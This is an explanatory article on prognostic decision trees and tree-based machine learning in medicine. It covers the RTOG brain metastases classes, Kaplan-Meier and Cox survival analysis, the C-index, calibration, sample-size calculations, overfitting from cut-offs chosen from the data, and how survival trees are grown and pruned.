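# Decision trees and tree-based machine learning in medical prognosis, and the risks of cut-offs chosen from the data

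## What a prognostic tree is and how its predictions are judged

A prognostic tree is a decision tree that doctors use to forecast how long a patient is likely to live, or how likely the patient is to die or deteriorate within a stated time. It consists of yes/no questions, each depending on the answer to the one before, that sort patients into groups called leaves. The forecast for a new patient is based on what happened to earlier patients in the same leaf. Most of the questions compare a measurement with a fixed value, called a cut-off, such as age 65. Researchers usually find the cut-offs by having a computer search the records of past patients for the divisions that best separate those who lived longer from those who died sooner. Statisticians call this method recursive partitioning, and they call a tree that predicts length of survival a survival tree.

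*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), a guideline for researchers who publish prediction models, defines a diagnostic prediction as the probability that a patient has a condition now, and a prognostic prediction as the probability that something will happen to the patient within a certain period. A surgeon can often check a diagnosis within days by taking a biopsy, but researchers can check a prognosis only by waiting. By the time the study closes, some patients have moved away and others are still alive.

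### The brain metastases classes

Cancers of the lung, breast and skin often spread to the brain, where the new tumours are called brain metastases. By the 1990s several teams had reported promising results from treatments such as radiosurgery, which concentrates a high dose of radiation on each tumour. Gaspar and colleagues (1997), in *Recursive partitioning analysis (RPA) of prognostic factors*, asked whether these results came from the treatments or from selecting patients who would have done well anyway. Their data came from 1,200 patients in three consecutive trials run between 1979 and 1993 by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG), an American research network. They grew a tree from 18 pretreatment characteristics and three treatment variables.

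They proposed three classes, defined by four characteristics. The first is the Karnofsky Performance Status, a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a patient manages everyday life. Patients who score 70 can look after themselves but cannot work, and those who score below 70 are in class 3. Patients who score 70 or more are in class 1 if they are under 65, their original tumour is under control and the cancer has spread only to the brain. Otherwise, they are in class 2. Median survival, the time by which half of a group has died, was 7.1 months in class 1, 4.2 in class 2 and 2.3 in class 3.

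Suppose that a woman of 58 has lung cancer with two metastases in the brain. Her Karnofsky score is 80, she is under 65, and treatment has brought the lung tumour under control. If a scan then shows a deposit in her liver, she is in class 2, with a median survival of 4.2 months, instead of class 1. Had her Karnofsky score been 60, she would have been in class 3 whatever the scan showed.

The classes are crude because they depend on only a few questions. The age question treats patients aged 66 and 85 the same, but patients aged 64 and 66 differently. Nieder and Mehta (2009), in *Prognostic indices for brain metastases*, pointed out that a Karnofsky score below 70 can result from the brain tumours themselves, a broken bone, pneumonia or a recent operation, and that class 3 puts all of these patients together. In every report they reviewed, some class 1 patients died within two months and some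 class 3 patients lived for more than six. An individual's survival can therefore be much shorter or longer than the class median.

### Survival when some patients are still alive

To estimate median survival, researchers must account for patients whose date of death they do not know. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that this happens when the study ends before the patient has died, the researchers lose touch with the patient, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. Statisticians call this censoring. A censored record still sets a lower limit on how long the patient lived.

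The usual way to use that information is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the estimated probability of still being alive against time. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* gives an example with ten patients, in which the event can be taken as death. One patient dies in the first 18 months, so the curve falls to 9/10, or 0.90. Two more are censored, leaving seven under observation. One of the seven dies by month 25, and the curve falls to 0.90 × 6/7, or 0.77. Another is censored. One of the remaining five dies by month 36, taking the curve to 0.77 × 4/5, or 0.62, and a fourth patient is censored in that stretch. Each patient counts in the calculation only while under observation. Counting all four censored patients as survivors would overestimate survival at the end, at 70%, and leaving them out would underestimate it, at 50%.

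The method assumes that patients lost to follow-up are as likely to die afterwards as those who stay, which the data cannot confirm. If people leave a trial because they are getting worse, the curve will overstate survival.

The curve shows how many patients are left, and the hazard is the rate at which they are dying at a given moment, among those who have lived that long. Dividing one group's hazard by another's gives the hazard ratio. Clark and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of 164 patients who had had surgery for lung cancer. Half of those on radiotherapy alone had relapsed by 232 days, compared with 402 days for those who also had chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.58, so at any point in time a patient on the combination had a 42% lower risk of relapse. They used the log-rank test to judge whether chance could produce such a gap. Each time a patient relapses, the test calculates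 how many relapses would be expected in each group if treatment made no difference, and it then compares the expected totals with the actual ones. The combination group had 54 relapses, where 70.6 were expected. Many programs for growing survival trees use the same test to choose between possible splits.

The standard regression method for survival data is the Cox model, in which each characteristic of a patient multiplies her hazard by a fixed amount. As *Application of Smoothing Methods for Determining of the Effecting Factors*, a study of gastric cancer, sets it out, the hazard at time t is

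h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + … + βₚzₚ)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape, the z's are the patient's characteristics, and each β is a weight estimated from the data. The hazard ratio for a characteristic is exp(β).

Yamamoto, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a prognostic scoring system for brain metastases*, fitted such a model to 64 patients in Tokyo whose brain metastases came to light at about the same time as the original cancer. A Karnofsky score of 70 or more had a hazard ratio of 0.55, and spread outside the brain had one of 1.97. A patient with both therefore has 0.55 × 1.97, or about 1.08, times the hazard of an otherwise similar patient with neither, and the good news and the bad roughly cancel. (With so few patients the multipliers are rough: the confidence interval for spread outside the brain runs from 1.09 to 3.56.)

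In a tree, the same fact can matter for some patients and not for others. In the RTOG classes, spread outside the brain does not affect a patient's class once the Karnofsky score is below 70. The Cox model applies the same multiplier for spread to every patient unless the researcher adds an exception, whereas a tree produces such exceptions by itself. Trees appeal largely for this reason, and because a doctor can follow one without a calculator.

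### Cut-offs, risk thresholds and chance patterns

The 65 in the age question is a cut-off, which divides patients by a measurement that goes into the model. A risk threshold applies instead to the model's prediction, and is the probability of the outcome above which a doctor would act, for example by operating or calling the intensive care team. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue that a threshold should be based on the consequences of acting and of failing to act. For surgery on a suspicious ovarian tumour they arrive at about 6%, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary operation. Researchers can then compare tools at that threshold by their net benefit, which weighs the patients rightly treated against those treated unnecessarily.

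A patient above a risk threshold may therefore still be likely to survive. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of deaths in neurological intensive care, nearly 70% of the patients the model classed as high-risk at another site survived to leave hospital. The researchers warned that such predictions could make doctors give up on patients too early.

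Choosing cut-offs from the data raises a different problem, called overfitting. The patient records that researchers use to build a model are its development data, and they contain chance patterns as well as real ones. Perhaps three patients with an unusual blood result happened to live for years. A computer that tries many measurements, each at many possible cut-offs, will find some of these chance patterns and build them into the tree. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, attribute overfitting to a modelling strategy that is too complex for the amount of data, such as one with too many candidate predictors or too flexible a method. An overfitted model appears excellent on its development data but does worse on new patients.

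The RTOG tree was open to this risk because it was built from 21 candidate variables. Gaspar and colleagues (2000), in *Validation of the RTOG recursive partitioning analysis (RPA) classification for brain metastases*, checked it on 432 patients from a later trial. Median survival was 6.2 months in class 1 and 3.8 in class 2, compared with 7.1 and 4.2 originally. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.72 and p = 0.22). This was an easy test, since the patients came from the same research network and the trial had not admitted anyone in class 3, but a badly overfitted tree would probably have failed it.

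Other groups repeated the exercise, and in 2009 Nieder and Mehta described the classes as the most widely used index of the past decade. The classes had become an established score, meaning one that doctors already use and that people other than its makers have tested. EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, is another. Anyone who proposes a new tree for a disease with an established score needs to show that the tree does better than the score.

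### Ranking patients: the C-index

One model's predictions can be better than another's in two separate ways. The first is that the model ranks patients correctly, giving higher predicted risks to those who die sooner. The usual measure of this is the concordance index, or C-index. Here are a model's predictions for five invented patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death within a year | What happened |
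|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Died in month 2 |
| B | 30% | Died in month 5 |
| C | 40% | Moved away in month 6, alive |
| D | 20% | Died in month 9 |
| E | 10% | Alive at month 12 |

Five patients make ten pairs. A pair is usable only if it is clear who died first. C and D are not a usable pair, because C may have died in month 7 or may be alive today, and C and E are unusable for a similar reason. Of the eight remaining pairs, the model put seven in the right order. A died before the other four and had the highest predicted risk, which accounts for four pairs. B died before D and E and had a higher predicted risk than either, which adds two, and D and E are the seventh. The model got B and C wrong, giving C the higher risk although C was still alive when B died in month 5. The C-index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

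When two patients in a usable pair have the same predicted risk, the pair counts as half. This matters for a single tree, which gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction and so produces many ties. A tree with three leaves is unlikely to score high, even if its classes are sound. *The Usefulness of Prognostic Tools in Breast Cancer Patients with Brain Metastases* gives a C-index of 0.58 for the RTOG classes in 285 patients with various cancers. Yamamoto and colleagues found 0.631 in their 64 patients. Both figures are closer to 0.5, the score for guessing, than to a perfect 1, though the gap between the class medians looks large.

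Censoring also affects the index itself. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* notes that two low-risk patients will often both be alive at the end of a study and so can't be used as a pair, which means the usable pairs are not typical of all pairs.

### Calibration: whether the risks are right

The other quality is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and what later happens. Suppose that a tool gives 200 patients a 20% risk of dying within a year. If it is well calibrated, about 40 of them will die. If 70 die, the group's real risk was 35%, and the tool has misled everyone who relied on it. A doctor who acts at a risk threshold of 30% would have held back from treating any of the 200, although as a group they were above the line. (When some of the patients are censored, the observed figure has to come from a Kaplan–Meier curve.)

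The C-index cannot detect this fault. Halving all five predictions in the table above would give A a risk of 30%, B 15%, and so on. The patients would stay in the same order and the C-index would still be 0.875, but the two sets of risks cannot both be right.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of two million patients in the United Kingdom that compared two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with an area under the curve (the equivalent of the C-index for a yes/no outcome) of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the customary threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would have selected.

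An overfitted model reflects chance patterns in the data it was built on, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme, too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk. The calibration slope measures this; it should be 1, and it falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. One model of coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, had a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

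A well-built model can also lose its calibration as patients and treatments change. The RTOG classes are an example. *Prognostic assessment in patients with newly diagnosed small cell lung cancer* (2019) applied them to 489 patients in Vienna, and Yamamoto and colleagues applied them in Tokyo.

| Median survival in months | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data, Gaspar and colleagues (1997) | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
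| Later RTOG trial, Gaspar and colleagues (2000) | 6.2 | 3.8 | not admitted |
| Vienna, small cell lung cancer only | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Tokyo, Yamamoto and colleagues | 57.2 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

In each row class 1 did best, and wherever there was a class 3 it did worst. But median survival within a class differed between rows. A doctor in Vienna who quoted the 1997 median to a class 1 patient would have given a figure almost five months too short. The Tokyo figure of 57.2 months comes from only five patients and deserves little weight. Better treatment cannot be the whole explanation for the gap between Vienna and the RTOG trials, because the Vienna patients all had one type of cancer and the RTOG trials included several.

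It is probably a large part of it, though. *Tailored radiotherapy for brain metastases improves precision and outcomes* (Bao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts median survival with brain metastases at roughly 8 to 16 months today, depending on the original cancer, compared with often under six months when whole-brain radiotherapy was the main treatment. The paper reports that doctors are replacing the RTOG classes with newer tools such as the Graded Prognostic Assessment, a points score with a separate version for each major cancer. Its makers updated it in 2020 using data from nearly 7,000 patients, and later studies have revised the lung cancer versions again.

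## Choosing the question, the patients and the sample size

Before growing a tree, researchers have to decide which patients it is for, when a doctor will use it, which outcome it will predict and how far ahead, and which of the doctor's decisions it will inform. It helps to start with that decision, because the other choices follow from it.

After a blood clot in a vein, patients usually spend some months on an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting. The doctor then has to weigh the risk of another clot against the risk of bleeding if treatment continues. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts whether people who have stopped treatment after a first clot will have another. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's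 prediction periods as one, two and three years, and cites a three-year risk of about 5% as the threshold for recommending more treatment.

One of the model's predictors is D-dimer, a protein fragment that appears in the blood when clots break down. Doctors measured it after treatment had stopped, often about 30 days later, so neither the model nor a tree grown from the same records can help a doctor decide whether to stop treatment. The three-year predictions also depend on a minority of the 1,200 patients, because half had less than 22 months of follow-up.

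Researchers working from old records can easily include predictors that come too late, because they can see the whole of a patient's stay. A blood test from the day before death predicts death very well but comes too late to be a useful warning. Even a carefully chosen predictor can have a timing problem. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors might move a woman to a specialist unit if her risk of complications is 50% or more. One predictor is whether she received magnesium sulphate before diagnosis or within 24 hours of it, which nobody can know for certain at diagnosis.

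Differences in how hospitals measure a predictor also matter, especially for a tree. Suppose a tree has a cut-off of 365 for a blood enzyme, and another hospital's laboratory method gives readings 10% higher. A patient whose reading would be 340 at the first hospital would have 374 at the second and end up in a different leaf. In a regression model, the same difference would change the predicted risk only slightly.

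*Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020) recommends using data that represent the patients and settings the model is meant for. A tree for the emergency department should not be built from intensive care records, however complete they are.

### What a dead-or-alive outcome leaves out

The simplest outcome to predict is whether the patient died or survived, as in a well-known tree for COVID-19 patients in Wuhan. This outcome works badly when researchers have followed patients for unequal times. Suppose eight patients have the same cancer, and the four with high enzyme levels joined the study recently because the hospital had just begun to accept sicker people.

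| Patient | Enzyme level | Months of follow-up | When the study ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 3 | Dead |
| B | High | 5 | Alive |
| C | High | 6 | Alive |
| D | High | 4 | Dead |
| E | Low | 30 | Dead |
| F | Low | 36 | Alive |
| G | Low | 28 | Dead |
| H | Low | 20 | Dead |

Patients with high levels died at about four times the rate of those with low levels. The four patients with high levels had two deaths in a total of 18 months of observation, or one every 9 months, while the four with low levels had three in 114 months, or one every 38. A tree grown on the last column alone would still put high levels in the safer group, because it would use only the number of deaths in each group and not the observation time.

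Fixing a horizon of one year solves part of the problem. At one year, all the patients with low levels were alive, A and D were dead, and the status of B and C was unknown. Counting B and C as survivors or leaving them out would give the wrong risk, as it would for censored patients in a Kaplan–Meier calculation. A survival tree avoids this choice because it counts B as alive for five months and does not assume that B was alive or dead after that. It also distinguishes a death in the first month from one in the eleventh, which a yes/no outcome at one year does not.

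A yes/no outcome does little harm if the horizon is short and the researchers can trace every patient. Death within 30 days of admission is a common example.

### Competing causes of death and missing values

When the outcome is something other than death from any cause, some patients will die before it can happen. Statisticians call such deaths competing risks. Suppose surgeons operate on 100 elderly patients with cancer. In the first year 30 die of heart disease and nobody relapses, and in the second year 14 of the remaining 70 relapse. The two-year risk of relapse is 14%. If the researchers treat the 30 deaths as censoring, a Kaplan–Meier calculation gives 14/70, or 20%, because it assumes that the dead would have relapsed at the same rate as the living.

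A doctor choosing a treatment for a frail patient needs the 14% figure. The standard remedy is to estimate the cumulative incidence, which keeps patients who have died in the denominator. Researchers can also predict "relapse or death" as a single outcome, which is simpler but combines two events that may call for different treatment.

Researchers also need a plan for missing values. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so dropping everyone with a missing result often leaves a smaller and sicker group. The usual alternative is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other data. Researchers then build a model on each completed copy and combine the results. This suits regression better than single trees, because each copy may produce a tree with different questions, and there is no natural way to average the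 trees. Doctors will also lack some values when they use the tool, so researchers have to decide in advance how it should handle the gaps.

### The minimum for a regression model

For years researchers judged the size of a study by a rule of thumb, at least ten deaths (or other events) for each candidate predictor. Riley, Snell and colleagues replaced it with a calculation based on overfitting, which makes the weights in a regression model too extreme. The shrinkage factor S is the number by which researchers should multiply the weights to correct this. In one model for patients with diabetes starting dialysis, built on 394 people of whom 84 died, S was 0.903, and the correction changed the weight for each Karnofsky point from −0.043 to −0.039. Riley and colleagues recommend enough patients for S to be at least 0.9:

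n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of patients and p is the number of parameters, or weights, that the researchers consider. The Cox–Snell R² measures roughly how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain in new patients.

The formula is based on the approximation S = 1 − p/LR, where LR measures how much better the model fits its development data than a model with no predictors. A parameter with no predictive value adds about 1 to LR by chance, so p/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit due to chance. LR grows in proportion to the number of patients. Writing it in terms of n and R² and rearranging gives the formula.

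With 10 parameters, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.10, R²/S is 0.111, and the natural logarithm of 1 − 0.111 is −0.1178. Multiplying this by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.01178. Dividing 10 by 0.01178 gives 849, so the researchers need about 850 patients. With 30 parameters they need three times as many, about 2,550.

The maximum R² for a yes/no outcome is well below 1. It is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do, so an R² of 0.10 is better than it sounds. When no earlier model exists, researchers commonly assume an R² of 15% of the maximum. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse* (2021), the plan for a study of depression, used this assumption and obtained an R² of 0.0945 for a relapse risk of 20%. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021) used the same assumption for ten predictors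 and obtained minimum sample sizes of 898 patients at a risk of 20% and 749 at 50%.

The example also shows why ten events per predictor is too crude. If 20% of the 850 patients die, there are 17 deaths for each parameter, and if 10% die there are 8.5. The second figure would fail the old rule, yet both studies meet the new criterion. (An R² of 0.10 is closer to its maximum when deaths are rarer, so it implies a stronger model, which overfits less.)

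Researchers should apply two further criteria and use the largest of the three sample sizes. One limits the optimism in another version of R². The other requires an estimate of the overall risk to within five percentage points, which takes 246 patients if the risk is 20%. For survival data, the calculation also depends on the time horizon and the length of follow-up. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease, calculated that it needed 1,756 patients with 183 events for 32 parameters and a five-year horizon. It had 2,067 patients with 215 events.

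That study counted every candidate before choosing among them, as the method requires. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* (2026), a study of 670 patients after lung cancer surgery, started with 23 candidates, or 5.9 events per candidate. It used the same data to pick five, then divided the events by five and reported the resulting 27.2 per candidate as adequate. But chance could already have affected which five of the 23 were picked. With the study's assumed R² of 0.15, the formula gives a required sample of 275 patients for five parameters and 1,262 for 23.

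Even a study that meets the minimum sample size may leave individual risks uncertain. In 2025 Riley and colleagues examined a planned model for predicting the return of breast cancer within five years, for which the minimum was 355 patients. They assumed that doctors would consider chemotherapy above a risk of 20%. Among women whose true risk was 30% or less, the model would put an average of 18% on the wrong side of that threshold. Narrowing the uncertainty interval for these women to 20 percentage points would take about 920 patients and would reduce the misclassified share to 12%.

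### How much more data trees need

These sample size calculations were made for regression, in which researchers can list the parameters beforehand. Suppose a study has ten blood tests, each with 100 different values among the patients. A tree-growing program has 99 possible cut-offs for each test, so it can make the first split in 990 ways, and it searches again within each resulting group. If the finished tree has three splits, entering p = 3 in the calculation would be badly wrong, because the program chose them from well over a thousand possibilities. Entering p = 990 would also be wrong, because neighbouring cut-offs divide the patients almost identically. There is no exact way to convert the search into a number of parameters, and the sample size calculated for regression is best treated as the minimum a tree would need.

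Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) made an early attempt to measure how much data different modelling methods need, in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They started from three groups of real patients, with head and neck cancer, serious brain injury and minor head injury, and copied each patient between 6 and 20 times to make large artificial populations. They generated new outcomes from known models, built new models on samples of increasing size from one half of each population, and tested them on the other half. Regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable before its optimism, measured by the area under the curve, fell below 0.01. Random forests, which average many trees, were still above that limit in most tests with more than 200 events per variable.

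Optimism makes forests look worse than they are, because they fit their own development data almost perfectly at any sample size. On new patients, the forests did about as well as regression. Single trees had less optimism but predicted poorly, and extra patients did not help much. With the brain injury patients, the authors once used a tree to generate the outcomes, so the true relationships consisted of cut-offs. Even then, regression scored 0.712 and the tree 0.702. The authors suggest that this is due to the search through all possible cut-offs and the tree's assumption that every question depends on the answers before it.

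Later work has tested how accurately the methods predict risk. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, used the records of 217,216 patients with heart attacks and related conditions, 6.3% of whom died in hospital. A sample-size formula for regression models gave 1,182 patients as enough to keep the average error in predicted risk to two percentage points. Boosted trees, which add small trees one after another, needed two to three times that number, even when the true risks came from a boosted model. Forests still had an average error of 5.2 points, almost as large as the average risk, with 15,105 patients, more than 12 times the formula's number.

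The forests in this experiment estimated risk by counting how many trees voted for death. There were so few deaths that the count was often zero, so other kinds of forest might do better. For survival data, Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation in which forests needed at least two to three times as many patients as regression, while boosting needed about as many as regression. They advise researchers who plan to use boosting to enter a larger p, counting several categories for each continuous measurement and the combinations of predictors. The ten predictors in their heart data came to 320 parameters when counted this way. With R² still at 0.10, the formula above would then give about 27,000 patients instead of 850.

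Riley, Whittle and colleagues currently recommend simulating the planned study. Researchers specify a plausible true model, use it to create a large artificial population, and draw a sample of the planned size. They build a model on the sample exactly as they intend to build the real one, including any tuning, and test it on the whole population. They do this about 1,000 times, starting from the minimum sample size for regression and increasing the sample until the results are good enough.

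In the pre-eclampsia example, the minimum sample size was 456 women. At that size, ordinary regression had an average calibration slope of 0.89, where 1 is ideal. Forests of shallow trees averaged 1.63, meaning that their predictions were too close to the average risk, and forests of deep trees averaged 0.62. Boosting had a slope of 0.22, so its predictions were far too extreme. The comparison favoured regression, because the true model was a regression equation and the boosted trees could have up to 15 levels, many more than usual. Yet even a regression method with built-in shrinkage needed about 1,000 women for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15.

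Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, conclude the opposite, that the regression formula greatly overestimates what forests and boosting need. They drew samples from 13 very large health datasets. For a Canadian health survey, they found that 100 people were enough for a boosted model, where the formula gave 3,667. But their target was only 85% of the area under the curve that the method reached with the full data. If the full data give 0.80, a model passes with 0.68, and since guessing scores 0.5, it has lost 40% of its advantage over chance. They did not test calibration, so their result may help someone who only wants a rough ranking of patients, but it gives no reason to trust a predicted risk of 20% from a model built on 100 people.

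Many hospitals will have too few patients for a tree. With 400 patients and an R² of 0.10, the formula allows four parameters, even for regression. Researchers can choose four predictors from earlier studies, keep any cut-offs that others have already tested, and build the model on all 400 patients, checking it by resampling instead of setting some patients aside. Often they would do better to update an established score.

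## Growing and pruning a single survival tree

*A review of survival trees* (Bou-Hamad, Larocque and Ben-Ameur, 2011) describes the usual way to grow a tree. A computer program starts with all the patients in one group, tries every cut-off of every predictor, and keeps the one that best separates the patients. It then repeats the search within each new group until it meets a stopping rule. Computer scientists call this search greedy because it takes the best split at each step without looking ahead. The resulting tree is usually too large, so the last step is to remove some of its branches.

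### Finding the first cut-off

Here are six invented patients and one blood marker. Each patient's number is also the value of the marker.

| Patient | Marker | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Alive at 30 months |
| 2 | 2 | Died at 24 months |
| 3 | 3 | Alive at 28 months |
| 4 | 4 | Died at 10 months |
| 5 | 5 | Died at 14 months |
| 6 | 6 | Died at 6 months |

There are five possible cut-offs, one between each pair of neighbouring values. To score the cut-off between 3 and 4, the program uses a log-rank test to compare patients 1–3 (the low group) with patients 4–6. At each death, the expected number of deaths in the low group is that group's share of the patients still under observation.

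| Month of death | Under observation | In the low group | Expected deaths in the low group | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.2400 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.85 | 0.6775 |

The low group had one death where the test expected 2.85. The variance shows how far chance alone would move that number. In the general formula, which Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) give in *Enhanced Survival Trees*, the variance at each time of death is

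V = d(Y − d) × L(Y − L) / (Y²(Y − 1))

where d is the number of deaths at that time, Y the number of patients under observation and L the number of those in the low group. When one patient dies at a time, it reduces to L(Y − L)/Y². The score is the squared difference between actual and expected deaths, divided by the total variance: (1 − 2.85)² / 0.6775, or 5.05. Statisticians call this number a chi-square. The other cut-offs work the same way.

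| Cut-off between | Deaths in the low group | Expected | Variance | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2.85 | 0.68 | 5.05 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 0.57 | 2.60 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 3.83 | 0.14 | 5.00 |

The program keeps the cut-off between 3 and 4, and would normally place it halfway, at 3.5. This cut-off scores only slightly higher than the one between 5 and 6, which separates patient 6 from everyone else. Without patient 1 in the data, the scores would have been 3.45 and 4.00, and the program would have chosen the cut-off between 5 and 6.

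Splitting off patient 6 scores so well because he was the first to die. Separating the first patient to die from the rest of a group of n patients always gives a chi-square of n − 1. (The expected number of deaths for that patient is 1/n, the variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), and later deaths add nothing because everyone left is on the same side of the split.) In a group of 200 the score would be 199, which almost no real predictor could match. The split is possible whenever that patient has the highest or lowest value of some predictor. With 20 continuous predictors, none related to survival or to each other, this happens about 18% of the time in a group of 200 patients and about 88% of the time in a group of 20. The danger therefore grows towards the bottom of the tree, where groups are small.

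For this reason, programs let the researcher set a minimum number of patients, and often of deaths, for each group. A minimum of two patients excludes the cut-offs at either end of the example, and the one between 3 and 4 then scores highest, with 5.05 against 2.60 for the next best.

Even with a minimum group size, small groups at the edges of a predictor's range can score well by luck, a problem called end-cut preference. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which the hazard changed by only about 10% at the middle of the range, and the chosen cut-offs clustered near the two ends. When the true hazard ratio was 0.37, the cut-offs centred on the right value. Schmid, Wright and Ziegler (2016), in *On the use of Harrell's C for clinical risk prediction*, found that this tendency is stronger when the program scores splits with the log-rank test than with the C-index.

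Zhou and colleagues smooth the cut-off during the search, so that patients near it count partly in both groups. On a predictor scaled from 0 to 1, a patient 0.02 above the cut-off counts as 73% in the upper group and 27% in the lower. If the score spikes at one cut-off but not at neighbouring ones, this smoothing removes most of the spike.

### Stopping and pruning

After the first split, the program treats patients 1–3 and patients 4–6 as separate groups. With a minimum leaf size of two, it can't divide either group, so the tree has two leaves. Median survival is 10 months in the high-marker leaf. In the other leaf, the Kaplan–Meier curve has fallen only to 0.67, so median survival has not been reached.

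Without a minimum, the program would keep splitting until each patient was in a separate group. Among patients 4–6, it would first separate patient 6, with a chi-square of 2.00, and then separate 4 from 5, with a chi-square of 1.00. Among patients 1–3, the best first split has a chi-square of only 0.50, and the split that follows has a chi-square of 1.00.

A stopping rule, such as refusing any split with a p-value above 0.05, can keep a tree from growing too large. But it can also reject a weak split that would have led to a strong one. Suppose patients do well if two markers are both high or both low, and badly if only one is high. If neither marker separates the patients on its own, the program stops before the first split, even though splitting on one marker and then the other would separate them perfectly. The common alternative is to let the tree grow too large and then prune it.

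LeBlanc and Crowley published the standard pruning method for trees grown with the log-rank test in 1993. They called their measure split-complexity:

G_α(T) = G(T) − α|S|

G(T) is the sum of the chi-squares of all the splits in tree T, |S| is the number of splits, and α is the penalty for each split. A branch is worth keeping if the average chi-square of its splits is greater than α. The program raises α from zero and, at each step, removes the branch with the lowest average chi-square. In the example, the two splits among patients 1–3 average 0.75, so the program removes them first.

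| Price per split (α) | Leaves in the best tree |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 4 |
| 1.00 to 2.00 | 3 |
| 2.00 to 5.05 | 2 |
| Above 5.05 | 1 |

LeBlanc and Crowley suggested a penalty of between 2 and 4 per split, which here gives the tree with two leaves. A penalty of 4 is close to 3.84, the chi-square value that corresponds to p = 0.05 in a single test. But because the program has carried out many tests to find the best split, that split's p-value is much too small.

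The chi-squares are also too high because they come from the patients the program used to choose the splits. If there are enough patients, researchers can hold some back and recalculate the scores on them. Otherwise they can use cross-validation, which divides the patients into, say, ten parts, builds a tree on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Zhou and colleagues point out that the program has to grow a new tree each time. Pruning the original tree ten times would not be a fair test, because the patients in the tenth part helped to choose its splits.

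Even after pruning, survival trees often remain overgrown, according to Kretowska and Kretowski (2024). Some researchers therefore merge leaves with similar survival, including leaves from different branches. Bou-Hamad and colleagues mention a study that merged 12 leaves into five prognostic groups. In a study of 991 people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease, Zhou and colleagues merged a tree's six leaves into three groups. The leaves they combined had nearly the same Kaplan–Meier curves. Merging makes the result easier to use, but the doctor can no longer read each group as a single path through the tree.

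Zhou and colleagues also found in simulations that hazard ratios between leaves were consistently larger in the development data than in 100,000 new patients. Median survival times differed much less between the two groups. Because the search maximises the difference in hazard, it exaggerates the hazard ratio more than the median, so the median is the safer figure to print on a tree.

### Predictors with many possible cut-offs

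A yes/no predictor, such as whether a patient smokes, can split a group in only one way, while a blood test with 200 different values can split it at 199 cut-offs. If neither is related to survival, the best of the 199 splits will usually appear to separate patients by survival better than the single split, so the program will choose the blood test. The problem is even worse for predictors with unordered categories, because the program can divide ten categories into two sets in 511 ways.

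Zhou and colleagues measured this bias by simulating groups of 200 patients with five predictors that had no effect on survival. A fair method would have picked each predictor about 20% of the time. The exhaustive search picked predictors more often the more splits they offered, and it picked the one with ten unordered categories most often. The bias persisted when all five predictors had real effects of equal size. It faded when a yes/no predictor had a strong effect and the others had none. The search chose that predictor more than 90% of the time once its hazard ratio passed about 2.7, but many real prognostic factors have weaker effects.

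Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis proposed the conditional inference tree as a solution in 2006. The program first tests whether each predictor is related to survival, chooses the one with the strongest evidence, and only then looks for a cut-off. If no predictor passes the test, it stops splitting. With survival data, it converts each patient's record into a single number, the log-rank score, before testing (*Unbiased split variable selection for random survival forests*, 2016).

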